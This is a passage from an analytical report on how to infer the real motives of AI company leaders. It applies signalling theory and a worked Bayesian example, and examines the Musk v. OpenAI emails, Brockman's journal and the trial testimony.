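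People seldom notice motivated reasoning in themselves. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) reviews studies in which most people think others are biased while they themselves are objective. Telling people about a bias, or instructing them to be fair, does little to reduce it. When Babcock and colleagues warned bargainers about self-serving judgments, the bargainers expected their opponents to make them but seemed to think they were immune themselves. A critic who has just read about motivated reasoning is likewise likely to see it in Altman but not in their own thinking.

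Listing the weaknesses of one's own case has worked better, but not always. Stark and Milyavsky tried it on law students from 12 American schools, whom they had randomly assigned to one side of an injury case. It reduced the bias in the students' predictions of what a court would do, but not in their opinions of what would be fair. An earlier study of practicing lawyers with real clients found no benefit even for predictions. The researchers suggested that people with more invested in the outcome may be harder to help. If so, the method may be less likely to help the head of a company worth $2 trillion.

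## How to test a claim about someone's motives

A chief executive who warns that AI could kill people and then orders more chips fits all four views of AI leaders. To tell the views apart, one has to look at what leaders say in private, what they do when pursuing their stated aims would mean giving up money or control, and whether their statements change when their interests do.

| View | Private words | Money and control | Changes in what they say |
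|---|---|---|---|
| They mean what they say | Match the public ones | They give up either when their aims require it | Follow new evidence about AI |
| Their warnings serve their companies | Calmer about danger, with more about rivals and sales | They give up neither unless it pays later | Follow the company's interests |
| They want power, status or a legacy | The fear may match, with more about who will be in charge or get the credit | A leader who wants power gives up money more easily than control | Follow the leader's position in the race |
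| They have persuaded themselves | Match the public ones | They seldom give up much, and sincerely believe they have good reasons | Follow their interests, and so do their private beliefs |

Comparing a leader's private and public statements can reveal that he is lying, but not that he has persuaded himself, because then he would say the same thing in both. If he has persuaded himself, his willingness to make sacrifices for his stated goal is better evidence of his motives, although a leader who refuses to give up control may sincerely distrust everyone else with it.

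An observer can learn whether a leader's statements follow his interests only when those interests change and the evidence about AI doesn't. This rarely happens, and Anthropic's growth doesn't qualify because AI models improved so much over the same years. A cleaner case would be a chief executive who began calling for a slowdown after his company fell from first place to third in a month, with no new findings about AI's dangers.

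### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. Much of what AI leaders say in public is close to cheap talk. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that economists sometimes wrongly assumed that such talk worked well and sometimes wrongly assumed that nobody should ever believe it.

A speaker can credibly convey more when his interests are closer to the listener's. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes an expert who knows something a listener needs to know before acting, but who would prefer a somewhat different action from the one that is best for the listener. It shows that the expert cannot credibly report an exact figure and in effect reveals only the range it falls in.

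Suppose Marta, the bridge builder, has measured the damage to the old bridge on a scale from 0 to 100, and the council thinks every figure is equally likely. The council wants to spend $1,000 per point of damage. Marta wants it to spend $10,000 more, because the money goes to her firm. If the council believed exact figures from her, she would add ten points to each one, so the council can't believe them.

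Marta can still credibly call the damage "minor" when it is below 30 and "serious" when it is above. The council then spends the average for the range, which is $15,000 for minor damage and $65,000 for serious damage. If the damage is 20, Marta would like $30,000. She truthfully calls it minor because $15,000 is closer to $30,000 than $65,000 is. If she wanted only $2,000 extra, she could credibly use five grades of damage instead of two. If she wanted $25,000 extra or more, the council could learn nothing from what she said.

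*Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, describes two extremes. A speaker can reveal everything to a listener who wants exactly the same thing, but can reveal nothing useful to a listener whose gain is the speaker's loss.

AI leaders and the public both want to stay alive, so a leader's warning about extinction can be informative even if he risks little by giving it. But it is likely to be informative only in broad terms. The public learns something when an executive says AI is dangerous, but very little more when he puts the risk at 25% rather than 20%.

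A leader's claims about his own motives are much less informative. Whatever his motives, he would like people to think he acts for humanity, because they will trust him with more. An altruist, a power-seeker and a profiteer would all say they were working for the good of the world, so saying it should hardly change anyone's opinion of which one he is.

### Costly signals

Actions can show things that words can't, but an action that takes a lot of money or effort isn't always informative. Spence (1973) explained why in *Job Market Signaling*, using schooling as an example. Some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, and the employer can't tell them apart. Schooling doesn't change a worker's worth, but each unit of it takes 1 in money and effort from the weaker workers and half as much from the abler ones.

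Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with one and a half units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. That much schooling costs a weaker worker 1.5, which is more than the raise of 1, so he doesn't enroll. It costs an abler worker 0.75, so he does. The employer can now identify the abler workers by their diplomas, even though the schooling taught them nothing. If schooling cost both groups the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer couldn't use diplomas to tell them apart.

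A sacrifice by an AI leader is evidence of the motive he claims if someone without that motive would have found it more painful or less worthwhile. A founder who turns down shares in his company gives good evidence that he is not in it for the money. This is much weaker evidence that he doesn't want power, since someone who wants to decide what happens to AI might not miss the shares either. To show that he doesn't, he would have to give up a vote or let someone else veto his decisions. If Musk gave away a sum that most founders would find painful to lose, an observer would learn little about his motives.

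Spence distinguished signals, which people can choose, from indices, which are fixed characteristics such as age. Early statements have become something like indices. Amodei chose his words in 2013, but he cannot now change them to suit the company he founded eight years later.

Governments also seem to trust actions more than words. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) used statistical methods to analyze more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958–63, and found that Soviet actions affected the White House's beliefs about Soviet resolve more than public or private Soviet statements did. This is evidence of what persuaded American officials, who may sometimes have been wrong about Soviet resolve.

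### What a false statement would cost

Most statements fall between cheap talk and statements that cannot be false. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, modeled these intermediate cases. Lying may bring a penalty if somebody checks, falsifying the evidence may take work, and many people dislike lying. In Kartik's model, almost every speaker exaggerates anyway. Listeners expect this and discount what they hear, so they would discount the plain truth too. Speakers exaggerate less when the deterrents to lying are stronger.

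The sources of evidence about AI leaders can be put in rough order, from the least trustworthy to the most.

| Source | What a lie would cost | Weakness as evidence of motive |
|---|---|---|
| Speech or interview | Some embarrassment, if anyone remembers | The speaker wants to win over the audience |
| Published essay | More embarrassment, since critics can quote the text for years | Advisers may have polished it |
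| Memo to staff | Colleagues who know the facts may object or resign | It is meant to persuade employees, and it may leak |
| Private diary | Almost nothing, but there is usually nobody to fool | The writer may be fooling himself, or writing for posterity |
| Securities filing | Lawsuits from investors and penalties from regulators | Lawyers draft it, and it seldom deals with motives |
| Sworn testimony | Possible prosecution for perjury | It is very hard to prove that a witness lied about his own motives |

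Staff memos are easy to overrate as evidence of motive. The head of a company with thousands of employees knows that any of them could leak a memo, so he may be writing partly for the press. A note to two co-founders is better evidence, although it may also be an attempt to persuade them.

The two sources at the bottom of the table, company filings and sworn testimony, are most reliable on matters other than motive. Investors can sue over dangers that a company left out of a filing, so companies list even unlikely ones. A paragraph about catastrophic AI in a prospectus is therefore weak evidence that the chief executive worries about it. A calendar can show that a witness lied about the date of a meeting, but if he falsely swears that he acted for humanity, almost the only evidence against him is what he wrote or told people at the time.

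Altman's answers on a podcast are not automatically better evidence of what he thinks than his essays. Schafer and Crichlow (2000), in *Bill Clinton's operational code*, compared President Clinton's spontaneous and prepared remarks and concluded that the spontaneous ones were the better guide to his personal leanings. But Dyson and Parent, who analyzed more than a million words spoken by Vladimir Putin, note that researchers disagree about which is more revealing. A prepared text gives a considered view that does not depend on how a question was phrased, but speechwriters help with it and can shape it for the public. Putin sounded slightly more cooperative in prepared remarks, probably because they included speeches welcoming foreign visitors.

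All of these costs discourage lying, and none of them discourages self-deception.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose a leader's main motive is power, profit or concern for the world, and an observer starts out thinking the three equally likely. The observer can use Bayes' rule to update these probabilities with each piece of evidence. He estimates how likely a leader with each motive would be to produce the evidence, multiplies each motive's current probability by that likelihood, and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

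| Evidence | Likelihood if concern | Likelihood if power | Likelihood if profit | Result: concern / power / profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 33% / 33% / 33% |
| A public warning about AI | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 39% / 35% / 26% |
| An early private message saying the same | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 54% / 42% / 4% |
| Record spending on computing | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 34% / 60% / 6% |

The public warning is weak evidence because a leader with any of the three motives would probably give one. The private message nearly rules out profit as the main motive, since a leader who was only selling something would seldom bother to warn a person who was not a customer. But it barely helps distinguish concern from power, because a leader who wants to control AI may be just as frightened of it. The spending then makes power much more likely than either of the others.

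That last step depends on the figure of 0.4, which assumes that a leader who cared about the world would usually spend less. But such a leader might believe that he has to stay ahead to do any good. If the observer changes 0.4 to 0.8, the final result is 51% for concern, 45% for power and 4% for profit, so profit is still unlikely. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about Amodei and still disagree about his motives because they chose different values for that one number.

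The figure of 0.1 may also be too low. If the private message went to a rich man known to fear AI, a leader who wanted money might well have sent it. Raising 0.1 to 0.5 leaves profit at 19% after the second step instead of 4%. The observer should not count ten similar emails from the same week as ten separate pieces of evidence, because whatever led the leader to write the first probably led him to write the rest. Real leaders have mixed motives, so the percentages are best used as a guide to which evidence matters.

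### Kennedy in public and in private

Researchers can check how well a leader's public words reflect private beliefs when records of the leader's private conversations survive. President Kennedy had a secret taping system installed in the White House in the summer of 1962. The political scientist Jonathan Renshon compared Kennedy's official speeches from that summer with transcripts of his private discussions in *When Public Statements Reveal Private Beliefs* (2009). *The Public and Private Beliefs of Margaret Thatcher* (Kostoulas, 2019), a student thesis at Leiden University, summarizes the study.

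Renshon measured what political scientists call an operational code, a set of answers to ten questions about a leader's beliefs. Five are about how politics works, such as whether it is basically harmonious or hostile and how much anyone can control events. The other five are about how to get results, including how to handle risk and when to act. Like Winter's motive scoring, the method scores a text numerically, in this case from its verbs. Kennedy's public and private codes were "remarkably similar".

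Kostoulas objects that Renshon ignored gender. A woman in power may have more reason than Kennedy did to hide her feelings, because voters often associate strong leadership with men. During the Falklands War, Thatcher showed only determination in public, but in a private memoir the following year she wrote of anguish, guilt and worry.

A more serious problem for judging AI leaders is that an operational code describes a general outlook and does not test any particular statement. That October, Kennedy helped end the Cuban missile crisis by secretly promising to remove American missiles from Turkey, and his officials denied there was a bargain. Scoring his verbs could not have revealed the promise. Kennedy also knew about the tape recorder, and he may have performed for his advisers as well as for the public. A similar match for Altman would suggest that his public outlook on AI is his own,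 but he could still have misstated his reason for a particular decision.

### ExxonMobil's advertisements and its files

The best-known study comparing a company's public and private statements found a large gap between them. In 2015 reporters concluded that Exxon had long known about the risks of climate change while denying them in public. According to *What Exxon Mobil Didn't Say about Climate Change*, an opinion article by two Harvard researchers, the company called the allegations false and "deliberately cherry-picked", and told people to read the documents and decide for themselves.

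In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) compared 187 ExxonMobil documents, including scientific papers, internal files and paid advertisements in *The New York Times* written to look like editorials. They recorded each document's position on whether climate change was real, caused by people, serious and solvable. 83% of the peer-reviewed papers and 80% of the internal documents acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by people. Only 12% of the advertisements did, while 81% expressed doubt.

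Part of the gap came from what the advertisements left out. The company discussed the danger of stranded assets, meaning oil and gas reserves that might become worthless, in 24 documents, but Supran and Oreskes found no mention of it in the advertisements. They concluded that ExxonMobil had misled the public.

*ExxonMobil Attacks New Study That Exposes Its Climate Deception…Again* (Mulvey, 2017), a post for an advocacy group, described the company's hostile response a day after publication. ExxonMobil's Vijay Swarup later objected, in a formal comment in the journal that had published the study, that it had treated Exxon and Mobil as one company, although they were separate until 1999. The objection was fair because Mobil had placed the earlier advertisements and much of the early research was Exxon's. Supran and Oreskes (2020) answered with additional documents in an *Addendum* to the study.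 They argued that Mobil had also done mainstream climate research while its advertisements cast doubt on that science, and that Exxon had spread doubt in public too.

The study is about companies, not what any individual believed. Scientists wrote the papers and other people wrote the advertisements, so the gap between them does not prove that any one person believed one thing and said another. Likewise, a frightened memo by a researcher at Anthropic would be poor evidence of what Amodei thinks. Testing Amodei's sincerity requires comparing his public words with his own private ones from about the same time.

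ExxonMobil sounded more worried about climate change in its internal files than in its advertisements. Critics suspect AI companies of the opposite. If AI leaders exaggerate danger to promote their products, their private messages should sound calmer than their speeches.

### Whose files are open

Musk's lawsuit made many of OpenAI's private records public, including emails between its founders and testimony under oath. Far less has come out about Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta from the inside. Other court cases have revealed some of Zuckerberg's emails, but those are mostly about social media.

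This difference alone changes the result of the invented calculation. Suppose a second leader has the same motives as the first and sent the same early message, but nobody has sued his company and the message hasn't become public. The observer has only the public warning and the spending to go on. Using the original figures, the observer assigns probabilities of 23% to concern, 46% to power and 31% to profit. The probability for profit is about five times the 6% calculated for the first leader.

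Documents released in a lawsuit can also make a leader look worse than his rivals. Lawyers choose exhibits to win a case, so they look for the most damaging sentence in a long exchange and may leave out the dull ones around it. Someone who has read dozens of embarrassing messages from OpenAI and none from Anthropic could easily conclude that Altman schemes and Amodei doesn't, when the difference may be that only Altman had to hand over his messages.

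It is fairest to read whole exchanges where available, and to treat a missing record as evidence only if somebody has looked for it. If opposing lawyers searched OpenAI's files for a message in which Altman laughed at his own warnings and found none, that counts slightly in his favor. The lack of such a message from Hassabis counts for almost nothing. At every company, older records are also better evidence than recent ones, because executives have now seen how their emails can be used in court and will probably write more carefully.

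## What the records in Musk v. OpenAI show

In August 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of turning a charity he had funded into a business. The case made public the founders' emails, text messages, notes of phone calls and a digital journal that Brockman kept. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* reproduces a January 2026 ruling in which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers set out the largely undisputed facts. These documents give an unusually close view of how the founders of a frontier AI company talked to one another before it had anything to sell.

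### A board of five

Altman emailed Musk on 25 May 2015, a few months after calling superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He wrote that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested that Y Combinator start a project in which the technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, and the people who built it would earn what they might at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

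Altman's blog essays left out this belief. It doesn't contradict his public call for regulation, since a law can make a technology safer without preventing it. But Altman gives no reason in the email to expect a new laboratory to be more careful than Google. He may have felt no need to, since Musk already feared Google's DeepMind.

A month later Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* lists it among the trial exhibits. The laboratory would build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Altman proposed five people to govern it: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and himself. When it wasn't obvious what would be good for the world, "the 5 of us would decide". Musk answered,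 "Agree on all."

Under the plan, Altman wanted to pay researchers partly in Y Combinator shares so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. Someone interested mainly in profit probably would not have proposed this. But he was willing to leave decisions about what could become the most powerful technology in history to five very rich men, including himself. This is only modest evidence that he wanted power, because he gave himself one vote in five, and a laboratory with ten employees and no product does not need a large representative body to govern it. In October he proposed a safety board as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, with himself and Musk as its first members.

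Altman also had a letter calling for AI regulation ready or nearly ready. He advised Musk that they should wait until the laboratory was under way, then release the letter with a message that the work had made Altman think about what limits the world needed. He expected more people to support it by then. He may have been right, but the delay also meant that the public would first hear of the letter from the head of a new AI laboratory, who would get some credit for it.

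### What they promised in public

The founders announced OpenAI in December 2015. Its founding papers committed it to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit" and stated that it was not "organized for the private gain of any person". Musk took great care over the opening paragraphs of the announcement because, as he told Altman, the "whole point of this release is to attract top talent". Less than six months after proposing the board of five, Altman wrote in a draft he sent back to Musk that AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few".

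On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded his co-founders an email from a critic, who argued that giving away AI research might be dangerous and linked to an essay by Scott Alexander. Sutskever replied within the hour that if a safe AI turned out to be harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of computers. He therefore thought that as AI came closer, "it will make sense to start being less open". He wrote that the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup" to the email, in which Sutskever also said that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes".

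This email is better evidence of selective emphasis than of false openness, though many readers have taken it as proof that the openness was a pose. The founders did intend to share their research at first, and "seek to" left them room to stop. Sutskever's reason for stopping was safety, and he gave it to three colleagues he had no need to mislead, which supports the view that the founders meant what they said about danger. His reason for being open in the meantime was commercial in a broad sense, since OpenAI was competing with Google for researchers, and the announcement did not mention it. In March Brockman drafted an answer for a *Wired* fact-checker. He wrote that giving away research was best in the short term but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately, and he did not mention recruitment.

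The announced funding was also less certain than it sounded. Musk told Brockman that $100 million would look hopeless beside the budgets of Google and Facebook, and that they should announce a commitment of $1 billion. "This is real," he wrote, and he promised to cover whatever nobody else gave. He eventually gave about $38 million. OpenAI (2025) cited the $1 billion pledge against him in its counterclaims. But according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition*, Brockman testified before trial that he never gave the $100,000 he had listed for himself in an email seeking donations, and that he did not believe Altman had given the $10 million listed there.

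Musk sounded frightened in his private messages from this period. In November 2015 he wrote that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term threat to humanity's existence, "then action should follow belief". The following February he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". His fear matched what he had said in public since 2014. But he wrote much more in private about who would be in charge, which fits the view that AI leaders want power.

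### The bargaining of 2017

A year after the announcement, Musk had doubts about the nonprofit. He told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that it "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", because people at OpenAI felt less urgency than their rivals. The cost of computing made the question pressing. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that OpenAI could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware, which was far more than it could expect from donors. OpenAI (2024) published Brockman's notes of a meeting that month, at which Musk said a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be right now. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. The founders then spent about two months arguing over who would control the company meant to replace the nonprofit.

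At the end of August, Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and acted as a go-between, sent him a list of Brockman's and Sutskever's worries. They would accept his having a lot of control if he gave OpenAI a lot of time, but not a structure in which one person ended up with absolute control of AGI. Musk called the list "very annoying" and told her to encourage them to start their own company. That month he also told his money manager to keep withholding the $5 million he usually gave OpenAI each quarter.

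In early September Brockman and Zilis texted about what Musk wanted, and one of them said he had sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50% and 60%. OpenAI describes this as a demand for majority equity. One table of proposed shareholdings gave Musk 51.20% and the other three founders 11.01% each, but Musk's money manager described the table as Sutskever and Brockman's proposal. They may have been writing down what they thought Musk would insist on.

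Musk set out his plan for the board on 13 September. He would appoint four directors and the other founders would hold three seats, so he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". OpenAI quotes those words in its commentary and prints the full email underneath, where the sentence continues "but this will change quickly". Musk expected the board to grow to 12 or 16 members, of whom he would appoint a quarter. He called that his minimum and added that if all the others opposed him and his allies, "we should probably lose". Two days later his staff registered a company for the purpose.

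OpenAI also reports that Musk said on a call that he did not care about equity for himself but needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) adds that he asked for full control because he had suffered from not having it in the past, and that he surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI. These are his opponents' accounts of private conversations, published while he was suing them. If the Mars story is true, he wanted the money for a project that would outlast him, which suggests that legacy motivated him more than wealth. In his filing, Musk said he had insisted that any new company support the nonprofit's mission.

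### "Honest Thoughts"

On 20 September, when they were about to accept Musk's terms, Sutskever and Brockman sent him and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that they had kept quiet about several concerns because they were afraid of losing the two men as partners.

Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that although he said he didn't want to control the final AGI, he had shown them during the negotiation that "absolute control is extremely important to you". For example, he had said he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he also said he hated the job. They were therefore concerned that he would keep control as AGI came closer, whatever he intended now. They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", so they thought it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator.

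They wrote to Altman, "We don't understand why the CEO title is so important to you," and added, "Your stated reasons have changed." They asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

Both arguments are sensible ways to infer a motive. If a person repeats a demand for a new reason after his first reason has been answered, the first reason was probably not what moved him. A person who keeps bargaining for something he claims not to want probably wants it. Neither inference is certain. Altman's reasons could have changed because he had learned something, and Musk could have wanted control mainly because he trusted nobody else with AGI. Musk's wish for everyone to know he was in charge suggests that he wanted status as well as power.

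Sutskever and Brockman were bargaining over their own shares, so they might have found it convenient to see ambition in Musk and Altman. But they also criticized themselves, admitting that they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions. They had not pressed Musk about control because they thought their equity was good enough, "so why worry?" They added that they had not spoken their "full truth".

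The email is the clearest evidence in the case that money affected a decision. By their own account, Sutskever and Brockman would have raised the question of who would control AGI sooner if they had not been expecting shares. But the prospect of money did not keep them quiet for good. They risked the deal by sending the email, and they lost it. They appear to have cared about the mission but partly talked themselves out of defending it.

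Musk replied nine minutes later, "Guys, I've had enough." He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who paid for them to create a start-up. He then withdrew his earlier offer. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" According to Zilis, Altman told her a day later that he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, whose messages he found inconsistent and at times childish. Altman did not answer their questions about his motives in either message.

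According to OpenAI, Musk then asked Brockman and Sutskever, through Zilis, to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats and promising not to leave for some time. A nonprofit has no shares, so the seats would have been little use to someone who wanted only money. A large donor might still want them to make sure his gifts were well spent, and by his own estimate Musk was supplying 70% of the cash. Later that autumn he proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla. He left the board in February 2018, and after OpenAI set up its for-profit arm, he declined the equity that OpenAI says it offered him several times. If OpenAI's account is right, these choices fit a desire for control, or a deep distrust of everyone else, much better than a desire for wealth.

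### Brockman's journal

Brockman wrote more frankly in his journal than people usually do in email. He wrote, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon," and then, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

News reports differ on when Brockman wrote these words. Atkins (2026), in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, places the question just days after he told Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers, citing the journal exhibit and Brockman's deposition, dated it to September 2017 without giving a day. Roytburg (2026), in *Musk vs. Altman*, also gives September. Both accounts can be correct, because Brockman sent Musk such an assurance through Zilis on 22 September. But the exact day affects what the words mean. If he wrote them before the talks collapsed on 20 September,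 "Elon's terms" were a majority stake for Musk, and Brockman was comparing two companies in which he would own shares. If he wrote them afterward, the terms were probably a commitment to the nonprofit, and he was worrying about what that commitment would cost him while telling Musk he would like to keep the nonprofit.

On either date, his company had promised not to exist for anyone's private gain, and he was asking himself how to make a billion dollars from it. The question does not show that money was his only or main motive. In the same passage he also worried about losing the ability to choose, and he put that loss first.

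He wrote much more on 6 November. Musk's lawyers quoted parts of that day's entry in a court filing, and OpenAI replied in January 2026 by publishing longer passages. The context greatly changes the meaning of some quotations but hardly affects others.

| Words that Musk's side quoted | What surrounds them | How the context changes the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI should remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor" (Musk, notes of a call in September 2017) | Musk was asking how to move from a nonprofit to such an endeavor in the form of a "B-corp or C-corp", both of which are for-profit companies. He wanted the nonprofit to survive in some form. | Greatly. Musk was helping to plan a for-profit company. |
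| "we truly want the b-corp" (Brockman) | Sutskever had said he could be happy in a nonprofit. Elsewhere in the entry Brockman wrote that they preferred the nonprofit to joining Tesla. | Somewhat. It was a strong preference and not yet a decision. |
| "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" (Brockman) | Just before this he wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit. Just after it he drafted a more guarded statement about seeing how fundraising went. | Greatly. He was giving himself a reason not to make the promise. |
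| "his story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him" (Brockman) | The sentence ends by saying that they still wanted the for-profit "just without him". A few lines earlier he wrote, "the true answer is that we want him out". | Hardly at all. The omitted words make it slightly worse. |
| "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" (Brockman) | He wrote this after a meeting at which Musk encouraged them to try raising money. | Somewhat. It sounds more like a scruple than a confession. |

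The Next Web told its readers that Brockman had called the nonprofit mission "a lie". He had written that a promise would become a lie if they broke it within three months. OpenAI did not create its for-profit arm until March 2019, sixteen months later, although by March 2018 Altman was telling Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. (Microsoft's chief technology officer wondered privately whether OpenAI's big donors knew.)

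OpenAI offers a narrow defense, that nobody ever lied to Musk because nobody told him they had accepted his terms. But Brockman had told him through Zilis that he would like to continue with the nonprofit, and on 6 November he and Sutskever told Musk that they wanted to get more results and raise money within it. Days later, Brockman wrote in his journal, under the heading "our plan", that they had been thinking of switching to a for-profit and that "it would be nice to be making the billions". In January he assured Musk that they would try their best to remain a nonprofit. Each statement to Musk may have been literally true, but together they suggested a firmer commitment to the nonprofit than Brockman recorded in his journal.

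According to Brockman's journal notes of 6 November, Altman said he had only "weakly held views" about the structure and mainly wanted Brockman and Sutskever to be happy and undistracted. If they would not be happy in the nonprofit, he was willing to work out a for-profit. Six weeks earlier, he had told Musk that he was enthusiastic about the nonprofit. He may have changed his mind, or been both enthusiastic and flexible, but he does seem to have told each audience something it would like to hear.

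The journal also contains evidence of status as a motive. Brockman wrote that if their fundraising succeeded, they would have shown Musk that they could "outperform him even at something he's great at". He also recorded moral scruples that nobody else was meant to read. He wrote that Sutskever thought it morally wrong to push Musk out, and he called converting OpenAI without Musk "pretty morally bankrupt". People can flatter themselves in a journal, but Brockman would have left out the billion dollars if he had been trying to look good.

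In an email to Musk at the end of January 2018, Brockman wanted more work on safety because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He also called the moral high ground "our biggest tool". Musk had told the others the previous September that in leaving the nonprofit structure they must "tell the story and not lose moral high ground". Both men treated their good name as useful to the project, which either a sincere or a cynical founder would have reason to do.

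OpenAI's longer excerpts do not include the sentence about $1 billion. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the company confirmed the journal was genuine but did not address that passage. OpenAI was right that Musk's lawyers had removed important context, but it also quoted selectively.

### Under oath

In his deposition, Brockman agreed that becoming a billionaire had been a secondary motivation for his work at OpenAI, and that "it definitely mattered". Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that, after taking the stand on 4 May 2026, he testified that his stake in the company was worth almost $30 billion. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked why he had not given most of it to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. The Information reported that Molo kept returning to the figure to suggest that greed rather than the mission had motivated Brockman.

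Brockman answered that when he received the stake, nothing suggested OpenAI would ever succeed financially (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He testified that his financial interests still came second to the mission, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. Molo compared him to a bank robber, and the judge struck the remark.

Brockman's deposition is more believable than his defense of the stake, because the admission hurt him and the defense helped him. But he could hardly have denied caring about money with his journal in evidence, so he deserves only limited credit for candor. The size of the stake reveals less than Molo implied, because nobody in 2017 could have been moved by what the shares would be worth in 2026. Brockman hoped then for a billion dollars, which is enough to affect anybody's judgment. His decision to keep the rest suggests that he still valued it, either for the money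 or for the standing and influence it brought.

Brockman testified that he put the mission first. The records are consistent with that but don't prove it, because his two aims, advancing the mission and making money, seldom conflicted until 2019. A for-profit company offered more computing power for building AGI and more money for Brockman. The aims did conflict in September 2017, over whether to give Musk control. Brockman and Sutskever at first kept quiet because of the shares they expected, then spoke up. Someone wholly devoted to either the mission or the money would probably have done only one of those things.

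Musk's own motives were also in dispute. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he accused Altman and Brockman of betraying a shared vision of AI for the good of humanity, while Altman accused him of trying to hobble OpenAI to help his own AI company. By closing arguments, Musk's charge was that they "stole a charity", according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. OpenAI, Altman and Brockman denied wrongdoing throughout.

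Musk asked for more than $130 billion but wanted it to go to OpenAI's nonprofit. This is only weak evidence that he wasn't motivated by money, because he is already so rich. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the for-profit conversion, which would have crippled a competitor of his own company, xAI. But someone who only wanted to rescue the charity might have asked for the same things.

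Musk's private messages support more than one reading of his motives. In February 2023 Altman texted him, "You're my hero," and said that Musk's public attacks on OpenAI hurt. Musk apologized for being hurtful but added that "the fate of civilization is at stake". This was the language of his public warnings, and he had no hope of impressing Altman with it. By OpenAI's chronology, Musk started xAI the following month. Two days before the trial, Musk texted Brockman about a settlement. Brockman suggested that Musk drop his claims against individuals, and Musk replied that Brockman and Altman would be "the most hated men in America" by the end of the week. The jury never saw that exchange because it was inadmissible. Musk's reply sounds much more like anger than concern for a charity, although he could have been furious with them and also frightened of AI.

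### What the jury decided

On 18 May, after three weeks of evidence and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory (Fortune, 2026), but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims (AI Law Wiki, *Musk v Altman et al*). Musk called her a "terrible activist Oakland judge" and said he would appeal.

The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI's founders broke a promise to Musk, and it is no evidence that their motives were good. The jury heard two claims: that the defendants had broken a charitable trust, meaning that they misused money given for a particular purpose, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. A verdict for Musk would not have shown that the founders' motives were bad, because people can misuse a gift for noble reasons, just as they can keep to its terms out of greed.

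A fraud claim would have tested sincerity more directly. Promissory fraud is making a promise without intending to keep it, so a jury would have had to decide what Altman and Brockman intended when they reassured Musk in 2017. In January Gonzalez Rogers had found enough evidence to let that claim go forward, but Musk took two other claims to the jury. Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law, told Roytburg before the trial that he doubted Musk could show an explicit promise never to create a for-profit subsidiary. He also pointed out that the nonprofit still existed. OpenAI valued the nonprofit's share of the business at about $130 billion.

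None of the founders' released emails from 2015 to 2018 shows Altman or Brockman treating the danger of AI as a useful story, although Musk's lawyers had every reason to look for one that did. The founders discuss rivals, salaries and control at length, and they sound frightened of AGI, or at least of AGI controlled by someone else. The emails are good evidence against the theory that OpenAI's founders invented their fear to sell a product.

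Brockman looks greedier than Altman or Musk in these records, but only his journal became evidence. Most of what the case revealed about the other two comes from messages they wrote to people they wanted something from. If Altman had written in a journal in September 2017 about why he wanted to be chief executive, he might look better than Brockman or much worse.

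## What leaked messages and colleagues' testimony show

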